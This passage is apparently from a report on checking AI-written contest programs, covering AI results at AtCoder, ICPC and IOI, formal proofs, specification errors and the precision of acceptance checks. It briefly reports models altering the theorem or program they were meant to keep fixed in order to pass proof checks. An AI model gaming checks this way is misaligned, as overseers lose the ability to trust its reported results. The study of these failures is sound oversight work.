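The International Olympiad in Informatics suits such a verifier because it limits each contestant to 50 submissions per problem. Deng and colleagues applied this limit to GPT-OSS-120B on the six problems of the 2026 contest, each worth 100 points. The model wrote 50 initial programs for each problem, or for each part that needed separate treatment. Arbiter reviewed them, and the model revised the rejected ones up to five times. None of this used up submissions, so the model could save them for the finished programs.

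| Stage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 240.49 |
| After one round of revision | 356.91 |
| After four rounds | 385.46 |
| With feedback from the official judge instead | 334.6 |
| Gold medal threshold | 361.12 |

These scores are averages over the possible choices of programs to submit. The programs actually chosen scored 390.20 on a separate judging site. Using Arbiter therefore raised the model's score from well below the gold medal threshold to somewhat above it.

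The comparison with the official judge is uneven despite the shared limit of 50 submissions. Each round of official feedback used a submission, so with the official judge the model started only ten programs per problem and submitted each up to five times. With Arbiter it started at least five times as many and used more computing power. Some of Arbiter's advantage probably comes from the extra attempts, and some of the rise after the first revision might have occurred without any feedback, as it did on the USACO problems. Still, the extra attempts are part of the benefit of a private verifier, because a contestant who can reject bad programs without submitting them can try many more.

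## Live contests where the system outscores the experts

A reviewer who can't solve a problem will have trouble judging whether a program solves it. This is now a practical difficulty, because AI systems at live contests in 2025 and 2026 solved problems that no human contestant solved. The official judge can still give a verdict on such a program, since the organisers wrote the tests beforehand and a computer can run them without anyone understanding the program. How much weight the verdict deserves depends on who ran the judging, how many attempts the system had, and what the penalty was for a wrong attempt.

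### The AtCoder finals of 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites some of the world's best competitive programmers to its World Tour Finals each year. In July 2026, the 12 finalists in the algorithm division also faced an OpenAI system in an exhibition match. One finalist, ksun48, listed "Lose gracefully to LLMs" as an aim for the event in AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English* (2026).

The system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up, tour1st, scored 4,300. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the contest lasted seven hours and no human solved two of the problems.

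The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) names C and E as the two problems no human solved, which fits the scores if tour1st solved D. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists 900 points each for A and B, 1,500 for C, and 2,500 each for D and E, so the only way to reach 4,300 is to solve A, B and either D or E. This rules out D and E as the two unsolved problems, although observers called both unusually hard even for AtCoder.

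OpenAI's system solved problems A, B and C quickly. Two hours into the contest, it had failed several times on D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E last. Each failed attempt was a false claim that a program was correct. Without a published count of these attempts, outsiders can't calculate an error rate.

The attempts also don't show how confident the system was, because AtCoder's rules often make it sensible to submit a doubtful program. AtCoder ranks contestants by points and uses time only to break ties, adding five minutes for each incorrect attempt. The system finished with the maximum score, so its penalties could have mattered only if a human had also solved all five problems.

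AtCoder judged the match and announced it on its own contest page, and the organisers gave OpenAI "humanity surrenders" awards at the closing ceremony. The result is therefore not in doubt, although OpenAI sponsored the event. Everything known about the system comes from OpenAI. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models there, said it was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of extra software that let it use more computing power, and that it had no internet access.

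### The ICPC finals of 2025

At the ICPC World Finals in Baku in September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. A problem counted only if a program passed every hidden test. Teams that solved the same number of problems were ranked by penalty time, which is the time taken to solve each problem plus 20 minutes for each earlier wrong submission on it.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, the best human team solved 11, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. OpenAI's system received the same problem file as the students and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). An OpenAI researcher confirmed that the system could run code but had no internet access (Willison, 2025).

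*OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the system solved 11 problems on its first submission and the remaining one on its ninth. Eight of its 20 submissions were therefore wrong, but this overall error rate of 40% describes the system poorly because all eight errors were on the same problem.

Human teams submitted wrong programs too. A copy of the scoreboard from UT Austin (2025) includes six teams that each solved nine problems and made between 11 and 20 submissions, so each had between two and 11 wrong ones. The system's eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes to its penalty time, but they could not have moved it out of first place, because a team that solves 12 problems ranks above one that solves 11 regardless of time.

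Gemini took part remotely under ICPC rules and started ten minutes after the teams. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, state that ICPC confirmed Gemini's solutions as complete and accepted, but did not validate the system, the processes or the underlying model. ICPC therefore did not verify Google's account of how Gemini produced the solutions.

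Lin and Cheng also say that a similar version of Gemini reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 finals in internal tests. That is weaker evidence than the live result, because those problems were already public and its training data could have included discussions of them.

There is no 2026 result to compare with these. ICPC originally scheduled the 2026 finals for November 2026 in Dubai but now lists them for 4–9 April 2027.

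### The Informatics Olympiad of 2026

At the IOI in Tashkent in August 2026, the top contestant scored 498.27 out of 600, as 24 Chasa's *Китай спечели 3 златни и 1 сребърен медал на олимпиадата по информатика* (2026) also reports. A team at Nvidia reports that its system, Ultra-CC, scored 535.4. The gold threshold was 361.12, and an open OpenAI model also passed it with Arbiter's help in the study described earlier.

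Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that they ran Ultra-CC during the contest on the same submission platform as the contestants. It had two five-hour sessions, no internet access, and 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute. They used up to 760 graphics processors and describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

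The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings, as Ficek and colleagues acknowledge. Readers have to take the team's word that it followed the rules, so this is the least well confirmed result here, even though the team has published the most about its method.

The system's lead over the top contestant is also less secure than it looks from one score. In five later runs, a more general version of the method averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest score would have put the system slightly behind the human winner.

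An IOI score is the sum of points earned on subtasks, not a count of correct programs. Each problem has subtasks with different constraints, and a contestant keeps the best result on each subtask across all submissions. Suppose the coin problem gave 20 points for amounts up to 5 and 80 points for the full range. The greedy program would earn the 20 points, although it is incorrect by the definition used here. Ultra-CC scored less than the maximum of 600, so it failed to earn full marks on at least one problem.

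| | AtCoder 2026 | ICPC 2025 | IOI 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI result | 8,300 points | 12 problems (OpenAI), 10 (Google) | 535.4 points |
| Best human result | 4,300 points | 11 problems | 498.27 points |
| Judging | AtCoder | ICPC | IOI platform, unsupervised run |
| Cost of a wrong submission | 5 minutes | 20 minutes, if the problem is later solved | One of 50 submissions |
| Organisers' confirmation | Result recognised at the ceremony | Google's solutions confirmed, but not its system | None |

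### What a wrong submission costs

The penalty affects how sure a contestant should be before submitting. Suppose a program has probability p of being correct, and a four-minute check would reveal any bug. Spending those four minutes avoids a 1 − p chance of incurring the penalty.

Under ICPC rules, submitting at once adds an average penalty of 20(1 − p) minutes, where p is the chance that the program is correct. This is less than four minutes only if p is above 80%. With AtCoder's five-minute penalty, p only has to exceed 20%. The IOI has no time penalty for a wrong submission, so almost any chance is worth taking while submissions remain. This assumes that time matters to the contestant, but it may not matter to a system far ahead on points. Still, an ICPC submission is usually a stronger claim of correctness than an IOI submission.

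Without a limit on submissions, a system could rely entirely on the official judge to check its programs. Suppose each program it writes has a 1% chance of being correct, independently of the others. A single submission will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% with 50 submissions and over 99% with 500. The accepted program may be good, but 99% of the system's claims to have solved the problem would be false.

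Unlimited attempts also make each acceptance less trustworthy because, as with AlphaCode's million programs per problem, the more programs are tried, the more likely it is that a wrong one passes by luck. A contestant could also use the verdicts to learn what the hidden tests contain, for example by submitting a program that deliberately crashes whenever the amount of money exceeds 50,000.

Results on the previous year's IOI problems show how much a judge can add by filtering. Ficek and colleagues scored a general version of Ultra-CC on one program per problem, and it averaged 304 points. It reached 505 when they had 200 programs judged for each problem and kept the best result on every subtask. The model was no better at writing programs the second time, so the gain came from making more attempts and using the judge to pick out the good ones.

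With only 50 submissions per problem, the same model still averaged 502 points. In each of five rounds, it wrote up to 200 programs per problem, and the team's software chose ten that differed from one another and submitted them. The judge returned a score for each subtask, and the model used these scores and three of its earlier programs to write the next batch. Its average was 343.9 after the first round, so feedback and extra attempts together added about 158 points in the later rounds.

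On the ICPC problems, where the judge reports only whether a program solves the whole problem, the average number solved rose from 9.0 to 9.6, then stopped rising. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives the model less information than subtask scores. But the two or three problems still unsolved were also the hardest in the set, which could explain much of the difference.

For the live contest, the team compressed the model so that it wrote 3.7 times as fast, although this lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. In the last round, the model wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem. It also wrote its own input generators and validators, and the team ran every program on 100 of the resulting inputs to choose the final ten. Over the five rounds, the model could write up to 1,800 programs for a problem but submit only 50, so the team had to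 do most of the filtering itself.

### What an official acceptance establishes

An accepted program has produced valid outputs within the time and memory limits on every test the organisers prepared. In a live contest, the problems are new, so the system can't have memorised the solutions, and it had no part in writing the tests. Official acceptance is therefore better evidence that a program is correct than a pass on tests the system wrote for itself.

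Passing a contest's tests still doesn't prove that a program is correct on every legal input. Over a thousand programs in UOJ-Bench passed a website's standard tests before somebody found a hack, an input that makes the program fail. Tests for a problem that no human solves may deserve particular caution, because fewer people have used them. On an ordinary problem, hundreds of contestants submit programs, and a correct one that fails can expose a faulty test. No team solved ICPC problem C, so its tests lacked that check. OpenAI's and Google's systems both got programs accepted on it, which is some evidence that the expected answers were right, but both programs could still fail on inputs that the tests left out.

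Problem C also shows what a verdict does not check. The task is to set the valves in a network of ducts so that liquid fills a group of reservoirs as quickly as possible. A duct can be partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. According to Lin and Cheng, Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of priorities, a standard technique finds the best setting of the ducts. The minimax theorem then turns the original problem into a search for the priorities that restrict the flow most.

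Gemini's program carried out this search with nested ternary searches. A ternary search looks for the lowest point of a curve by comparing two points and discarding the part of the range that can't contain the minimum. This works if the curve has a single valley, but if it had two, the search could discard the one containing the minimum. Passing the tests shows that the search gave acceptable answers on those inputs. The judge doesn't check that the curve always has a single valley, so somebody has to prove this to show that the search works on every input.

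### The work left for the organisers

A problem that no contestant solves can still have a known solution. The organisers write a reference solution without the contestants' time limit and use it to compute the expected answers. They also have to state the problem precisely, decide which inputs are legal, write a validator, and design tests that catch wrong or slow programs. Language models can now draft many of the tests, but someone has to decide whether those tests match the intended problem.

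Some of this work is a matter of taste. In a Codeforces (2025) discussion of the ICPC finals, a contest judge asked for opinions on the problems, and a reader replied that replacing problem H could have made the set much better.

Ficek and colleagues relied on this human work, although they automated much of their own. They collected 22,000 problems from past contests and programming websites, along with reference solutions and any available official tests. Their software checked that known correct solutions got the expected score and that known incorrect ones failed. They also ran programs written by a language model on the tests, which exposed garbled statements, missing files and other faults that the reference solutions had not revealed. For reinforcement learning, where a faulty test would reward the wrong programs, they initially selected only 4,000 problems with reliable tests.

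The need for a trusted solution would become a serious obstacle if systems began to solve problems that the organisers could not. Sometimes a checker doesn't need a trusted solution. If a problem asks for any set of coins that adds up to 6, the checker only has to add up the output. But if it asks for the fewest coins, the checker also has to confirm that no smaller set exists. Problem C presents the same difficulty. Anyone can calculate how long a given setting takes to fill the reservoirs, but showing that no other setting is faster requires a trusted solution or a proof.

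## Machine-checked proofs of contest programs

Every check described so far either tries a program on some of its inputs or relies on somebody's judgement. A proof can cover all the legal inputs, and a computer can check each step. Such proofs used to take so much expert labour that few programs had one. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee et al., 2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose development reportedly took more than 20 person-years. Language models can now write proofs for many contest programs in minutes. But a proof only shows that the program meets a formal statement of the problem, and that statement can be wrong.

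### Specification, proof and proof checker

The formal statement, called a specification, has two parts. The precondition describes the legal inputs, much as a validator does. The postcondition describes the acceptable outputs for each input, as a contest checker does. A proof is an argument that the program gives an acceptable output on every legal input, and a proof checker is software that verifies the argument.

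*AlgoVeri* (2026) compares three systems for writing such proofs. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, which handles programs written in Rust, the proof's author adds hints to the code and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. The most common hint is a loop invariant, a statement that remains true after each pass through a loop. In Lean, which mathematicians also use, the proof's author writes commands that build the proof step by step, and a core program called the kernel checks the result. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that Lean suits language models because it shows the intermediate steps, whereas an automatic solver gives little explanation when it fails.

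### The coin problem as a theorem

For the problem with coins of 1, 3 and 4, let f(n) be the number the program prints for the amount n. The specification "returns the least number of coins" says that two conditions hold for every n from 1 to 100,000:

1. There are whole numbers a, b, c ≥ 0 with a + 3b + 4c = n and a + b + c = f(n).
2. For all whole numbers a, b, c ≥ 0 with a + 3b + 4c = n, f(n) ≤ a + b + c.

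Here a, b and c are the numbers of coins of each value. The first condition is that some payment uses exactly f(n) coins, and the second is that no payment uses fewer.

The greedy program prints f(6) = 3. Taking a = 0, b = 2 and c = 0 gives a payment of 6 with two coins, so the second condition would require 3 ≤ 2. The greedy program therefore doesn't meet this specification, and a sound proof checker can't accept a proof that it does. Anyone who tried to write one would get stuck when they had to show that starting with the largest coin never uses more coins than necessary.

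The program that stores the fewest coins for each amount does have a proof. The proof uses the loop invariant that every result stored so far is the true minimum. Each new result preserves this invariant, by the earlier argument about the last coin in a payment.

Suppose someone writes a specification that says only that the program "returns coins that sum to the amount". For a program that prints a number, this keeps the first condition and drops the second. The greedy program meets this weaker specification, and the proof is easy. The invariant is that the value of the coins taken so far plus the amount still to pay equals n. The amount still to pay falls in every round and reaches zero because a coin of 1 always fits. The proof checker would accept this proof, and the program would still print 3 for the amount 6.

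### Code, specifications and proofs by models

Several benchmarks measure how well models write each part. Some supply the specification and ask only for code and a proof. *Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025) describes FVAPPS, a set of 4,715 problems based on APPS, with Lean theorems written by a language model. In a sample of about 100 problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs for all but seven. It proved only 30% of the sample's 406 theorems, and Gemini 1.5 Pro proved 18%. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) takes the same approach on a larger scale in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

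VERINA (Ye and colleagues) has 189 Lean problems and also requires models to write specifications. A year later, *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) did the same for 1,006 problems from Codeforces and the practice site LeetCode, using Rust and Verus. The table shows the best model on each benchmark, with one attempt per task. For the proof task, the model received a correct program and a specification.

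| Benchmark and model | Code | Specification | Proof | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, o3 | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| VeriContest, GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |

Failing to find a proof is weak evidence that a program is wrong. The online judges had accepted all of VeriContest's programs, but a supervisor who accepted only those that GPT-5.5 could prove correct on its first attempt would have rejected about 86% of them.

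Models do much better when they are given the error messages from failed proofs. On 200 of the VeriContest problems, GPT-5.5 proved 14.5% after one round of repair and 48.5% after ten. With ten independent attempts and no error messages, it proved 20.5%.

In the newest work, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated an earlier, 1,007-problem edition of the benchmark into 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. The official check accepted 71% of the proofs on the first submission and all of them within seven. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, tried each theorem first and Opus took over the failures, Luna proved 1,146 of the theorems, and the recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643.

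These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.8% because Opus had tools, worked examples and unlimited private runs of Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also ran it on the original Verus task, without these aids, for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It proved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten rounds. Those published proofs may have been in its training data, though there were no Lean versions for it to have been trained on. The team works for Asymptotic, the company that built the verifier, and nobody else appears to have repeated the run.

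The perfect score is also partly due to how Xie and colleagues chose the problems. They attempted 1,360 and dropped 354 because an AI agent and a human expert couldn't finish the proof in two stages of 20 minutes each. In 159 of those, the difficulty was proving that a greedy method or a table-filling method like the one for coins gives the best possible answer. None of the Codeforces problems they considered was rated above 1900, so all would count as easy on the scale the Olympiad medallists used. The result is weak evidence about proofs for the problems that only AI systems solved in live contests.

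Repeated attempts do less harm with a proof checker than with tests, because a wrong program can pass tests by luck, but a false theorem has no proof. This protection disappears if the model can change the theorem. In Xie and colleagues' proof task, 36% of GPT-5.5's failures were answers that altered the specification or the program it was supposed to leave unchanged. Serbanuta and colleagues required the theorem to match the original byte for byte, and rejected any proof that relied on "sorry", a Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof.

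### Errors in the specification

The main objection to machine-checked proof is that it moves the error from the program to the specification. For example, Xie and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write the specification, program and proof for a LeetCode problem about finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Claude wrote a correct program, but its postcondition required only that the result contain two numbers. Verus accepted the proof, but with that postcondition it would also have accepted a program that returned 7 and 7 for every input.

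FVAPPS has the same weakness. One of its problems asks for the smallest number of coins needed to win every vote in an election, where some voters will follow if enough others do. The four theorems to prove are that the answer is at least zero, that it is at most the sum of all the bribes, and that it is zero when no voter needs persuading, stated once in general and once for a particular voter. A program that always returns 0 satisfies all four. Dougherty and Mehta gave a person ten hours on this problem, and that person wrote a genuine attempt at a solution but didn't finish any of the proofs. These theorems therefore make the program that always returns 0 far easier to certify than a real attempt.

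Thakur and colleagues criticised the FVAPPS specifications for this reason and had people write the specifications for CLEVER, a set of 161 short Lean problems. Each specification took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review. A year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters used AI agents to audit the set and found errors in 80 of the specifications (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026). Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted every finding.

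In 48 of the 80, the author had made a mistake in expressing the idea in Lean, most often by writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For the coin problem, the specification should require the program to print the least number of coins if the amount is at least 1. With "and", it also requires every amount to be at least 1. No program can satisfy that for an amount of 0, so even a correct program cannot be proved to meet the specification.

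A specification can be too strong, which excludes correct programs, or too weak, which admits wrong ones. (The papers call these faults unsoundness and incompleteness, but Ye and colleagues use the two terms in the opposite way to Xie and colleagues.) Proving that a correct program meets a specification shows that the specification isn't too strong for that program, but not that it is strong enough, because weakening a specification usually makes the proof easier. In Sosso and colleagues' audit, each of the three agent systems proved programs correct against 24 to 34 of the faulty specifications. Proof attempts exposed only about half of the errors.

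CLEVER guards against weak model-written specifications by requiring the model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. This safeguard depends on the hidden specification being right. It can also fail when both specifications are impossible to satisfy. For example, "the program returns fewer than zero coins" and "the program returns a number that is both odd and even" are equivalent under CLEVER's definition because no program satisfies either. Sosso and colleagues found two proofs of equivalence between specifications that no program can satisfy.

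A model's specification can also be reasonable and still fail the equivalence test, if the description has more than one sensible reading. The three agent systems in the audit did far better when Sosso and colleagues allowed for this:

| Agent's model | Valid specification | Program proved against a sound reference | All three parts, own specification | All three parts, CLEVER's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
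| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 89.7% | 96.2% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 92.3% | 90.4% | 34.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 67.9% | 75.2% | 21.7% |

In 2025, older models with a ten-minute limit solved at most one of 161 problems under CLEVER's rules. The high percentages in the first and third columns need some caution, because the agents judged which of their own specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected only Claude's work systematically.

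Many of the conflicting readings were about which inputs the program had to handle. Contest problems should cause fewer of these conflicts than the short HumanEval descriptions that CLEVER used, because their constraints specify the allowed inputs.

### Testing and reading specifications

One reply to the objection is to test the specification before relying on it, by checking that it accepts correct pairs of inputs and outputs and rejects incorrect ones. For the coin problem, it should accept the answer 2 for the amount 6 and reject the answers 1 and 3. The weaker specification accepts 3, because 4 + 1 + 1 uses three coins, and this exposes the missing condition.

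In this example, the specification is easier to test than the program. The greedy program gives the right answer for seven of the first eight amounts, but the weaker specification accepts some wrong answer for every amount from 3 upwards. For an amount of 3, for instance, it accepts the answer 3 because 1 + 1 + 1 is also a payment. The tester can try wrong answers directly, without having to find an input on which a particular program fails.

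Xie and colleagues did this on a large scale. For each correct program, they asked a language model for five subtly broken versions and made many more with software that changes small pieces of code. They collected the wrong outputs from these versions and also altered correct outputs directly, which gave a median of 2,610 wrong answers per problem. They were then able to convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions into programs that could judge these answers. Of those 854, 60 accepted at least one wrong answer. For example, the specification for the sorted-list problem originally allowed a program to report the positions −9 and −8.

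Two experts read each of the other 152 postconditions and found 13 that were too weak. Their first verdicts agreed on 131 of the 152. In one case where they disagreed, a problem about using up slices of tomato and cheese, the specification required that a solution exist if the program returned two numbers. It should also have required the program to return two numbers whenever a solution existed, because as written it let the program return nothing in that case.

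Altogether, the checks led to corrections in 132 specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark. Experts reviewed the harder postconditions and tests covered the easier ones, so each method may have missed errors that the other could have caught. Xie and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the remaining specifications are free of errors.

Reading a specification instead of the program saves only some effort. In VeriContest, the median specification is 26 lines long and the median program is 33. The reader can skip the proof, which has a median length of 94 lines, and doesn't have to understand why the algorithm works, but must know the formal language well enough to notice an "and" that should be an "if".

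Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate every VeriContest specification for their own system, which could have introduced new errors. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of the restated versions. An AI agent compared many of the others with the originals and found no errors, but for two groups totalling 178 specifications it reviewed a sample of only 40. The remaining 138 had neither a completed test nor an individual review. Finding no errors in a sample of 40 is still compatible with an error rate of roughly 7%.

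### Running time and the machine that runs the program

The proofs in these benchmarks show that a program finishes and gives an acceptable output, but usually not how long it takes. Somebody could prove that the program that lists every sequence of coins returns the least number, but it is still an incorrect solution because it is far too slow for large amounts.

Xie and colleagues deal with this by also submitting each reference program to the online judge, which enforces the time and memory limits. Their specification for the sorted-list problem doesn't cover speed, so a program that reads the whole list would meet it, even though the problem requires a method whose number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

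Formal specifications may encourage slow programs. When models wrote code from the ordinary description alone, very few programs ran out of time. When they also received the formal specification, 42 of Claude Opus 4.7's 1,006 programs and 24 of GPT-5.5's ran out of time. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models turned logical conditions directly into code. A condition such as "no payment uses fewer coins" would then become a loop over every possible payment.

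A specification could limit the number of steps, and a proof could show that the program that fills in the coin table stays within that limit. The proof would not show that the program finishes within one second, because its running time also depends on the compiler and the computer.

The program a proof describes can also differ from the one that runs. Serbanuta and colleagues wrote proofs about Lean translations of the Rust programs, and for 27 problems they first had to rewrite part of the program or specification by hand or with an agent. They compared translations with the original programs on 19,555 test cases from 105 problems and found no differences, but they did not test most of the 1,007 translations this way.

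The software that a verified program runs on can have bugs. *FVSpec* (2026) cites a test of lean-zip, a verified library, on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The test exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

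## What the error rates imply for overseeing generated code

Few generated programs come with a machine-checked proof, so a supervisor usually has to rely on a check that makes mistakes. Studies measure how often such checks err on programs already known to be correct or incorrect, but the supervisor needs to know how likely a program is to be correct once the check has accepted it. This probability, the precision of acceptance, depends on the base rate of correct programs as well as on the check.

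### From error rates to precision

Let p be the base rate, t the share of correct programs that a check accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Correct programs that get through make up a share pt of the whole pile, and incorrect ones make up (1 − p)f. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the same two products to count true and false acceptances. The precision is therefore

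pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

For the student reviewers, Wen and colleagues published the false acceptance rate f but not t, the share of correct programs accepted. If half of 1,000 programs are correct and students accept 90% of those, they accept 450 correct programs. At the earlier false acceptance rate of 29.6%, they also accept 148 incorrect ones, so the precision is 75%. At the later rate of 47.9%, they accept about 240 incorrect ones, and the precision falls to 65%. The 90% is generous, since the rough estimate above suggests that students rejected a third of the correct programs. In that case, the precision would be 69% at the earlier rate and 58% at the later one.

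The table below uses the rates worked out earlier for Arbiter and GPT-5.5 on the harder USACO problems. It also includes the partly trained version of Arbiter that Deng and colleagues tested without a deduction for false acceptances.

The last four columns show how often an acceptance would be right at different base rates:

| Check | t | f | p = 90% | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
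| Students, before the extra training | 90% (assumed) | 30% | 96% | 75% | 25% | 3% |
| Students, after it | 90% (assumed) | 48% | 94% | 65% | 17% | 2% |
| Arbiter, partly trained | 77% | 11% | 98% | 88% | 44% | 7% |
| Arbiter, finished | 67% | 7% | 99% | 91% | 53% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 4% | 99% | 95% | 70% | 18% |
| Arbiter, rejecting only with a confirmed failing input | 100% | 21% | 98% | 83% | 35% | 5% |

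A model may solve nearly all the problems in a benchmark or almost none. GPT-5.5 wrote working programs for 97.5% of the VeriContest problems, while ChatGPT-4o-latest solved about 1% of those in *Humanity's Last Code Exam*.

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by t/f, which is 7 for the partly trained Arbiter. Odds of 9 to 1 become 63 to 1, odds of 1 to 9 become 7 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 7 to 99.

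The last row of the table shows a supervisor who ignores Arbiter's verdict and rejects a program only when an input makes it fail. This supervisor rejects no correct programs but accepts three times as many incorrect ones as a supervisor who follows the verdict.

### The rates depend on who wrote the program

The table keeps t and f fixed while the base rate changes. In practice all three tend to change together, because a different base rate usually means different problems or a different model. In the repair experiment, for example, Arbiter's false acceptance rate was 9.7% on GPT-OSS-120B's programs and 2.7% on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's. About 69% of GPT-OSS-120B's programs were correct, compared with 46% of Qwen's. Despite this lower base rate, precision was slightly higher on Qwen's programs, at 97% compared with 96%.

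Two studies of this effect seem to contradict each other. For *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs for HumanEval, kept those that passed its original tests, and ran them on HumanEval+, a version with many more tests. They report that weaker models have a higher false positive rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used the same programs and reports that stronger models have a higher rate, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

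Both can be right, because they use the term for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues plot the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus the precision. Iyengar's figure is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is f. If the tests accept every correct program, and the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, then Iyengar's rates give a precision of 88% for the weak model and 95% for the strong one. The tests accept the strong model's wrong programs about twenty times as often, but it writes so many fewer of them that its accepted programs are still more likely to be correct.

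A team that switches to a stronger model therefore can't keep using the old value of f. Resetting the pass mark may help if the check gives a numerical score, but ordinary tests have no pass mark to reset. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored two Llama models' wrong answers to mathematics questions. With a fixed pass mark, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. When the pass mark was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine.

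### The cost of being wrong

How much precision a supervisor needs depends on what the mistakes cost. Let P be the probability that a program is correct, C_a the cost of accepting an incorrect program, and C_r the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting costs (1 − P)C_a on average, and rejecting costs P × C_r. Accepting is cheaper only if

P > C_a / (C_a + C_r).

If accepting a wrong program and rejecting a correct one are equally harmful, the threshold for accepting a program is a 50% chance that it is correct. If a bug takes 20 hours to track down later and replacing a correct program takes one hour, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

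At a base rate of 50%, a program that the finished Arbiter approves has a 91% chance of being correct, which is too low for the supervisor to accept it. Accepting it would lose 1.8 hours on average, and rejecting it about 55 minutes. A further check that settled the question would be worth doing if it took up to 55 minutes. At a base rate of 90%, the chance of being correct rises to 99%, and the supervisor should accept. Given these time losses, Arbiter's approval is enough whenever the base rate is above about two thirds.

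P has to come from measured results, not from the overconfident estimates that models give for their own programs.

A check can also be too strict for the task. Iyengar analysed a coding agent's patches for SWE-bench Verified, along with a language model's estimate of whether each patch worked. When the agent had one attempt, submitting every patch solved 32.5% of the problems, while submitting only those rated above 50% solved 25.1%. The benchmark scores a wrong patch the same as a missing one, so C_a was zero and every patch was worth submitting. For a company that has to deal with the wrong patches, C_a would be above zero, and filtering could be worthwhile.

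### Keeping the first program that passes

A common way to use a check is to generate programs until one passes. If every program for a problem has the same chance of being correct, the first one accepted is correct with a probability equal to the precision, however many came before it. Iyengar gives the chance of ending up with a correct program within N attempts as

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

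where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the check accepts any one program. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the precision is a ceiling that no number of attempts can raise.

If 1% of a model's programs for a problem are correct, a check with the partly trained Arbiter's error rates will almost certainly accept a program within 50 attempts, and that program will be correct about 7% of the time. With a perfect check, the chance of getting a correct program within 50 attempts would be about 40%, as calculated earlier.

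Across a set of problems the outlook gets worse with each attempt, because problems differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+. In 58% of the problems, which count as easy, 87% of the model's programs are correct. In the rest, only 13% are. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. These figures give the following results:

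| Attempt | Chance that the problem is hard, if all earlier attempts failed | Precision if this attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | Over 99% | 38% |

The tests are the same for every attempt. But most easy problems are settled on the first attempt, so a problem that is still open is probably a hard one, for which most programs are wrong.

The number of attempts worth making then depends on how much harm a wrong program does compared with the good a correct one does. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50% and the supervisor should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice as large, the threshold is 67% and only the first attempt is worth making. If it is ten times as large, the threshold is 91% and the model isn't worth using on these problems.

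Stroebl and colleagues found much the same with real programs. They drew 200 programs per problem from four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models and set the penalty for accepting a wrong program at four times the value of a correct one. The best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though the analysis ignored the computation each attempt used. With lower penalties, it was worth letting the Code Llama models make many more attempts, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

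Several weaker models had accuracy ceilings below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single program, so even unlimited attempts would not let them match it. One of the wrong programs that passed was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded each one down to a whole number. HumanEval's tests for that problem contained only whole numbers, so a program with this mistake would always pass.

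The models in this study are old and the tasks are short functions. Stroebl and colleagues also left out the problems where the tests rejected correct programs. The ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to newer models too, but it can be close to 100% if the base rate is high or f is very small.

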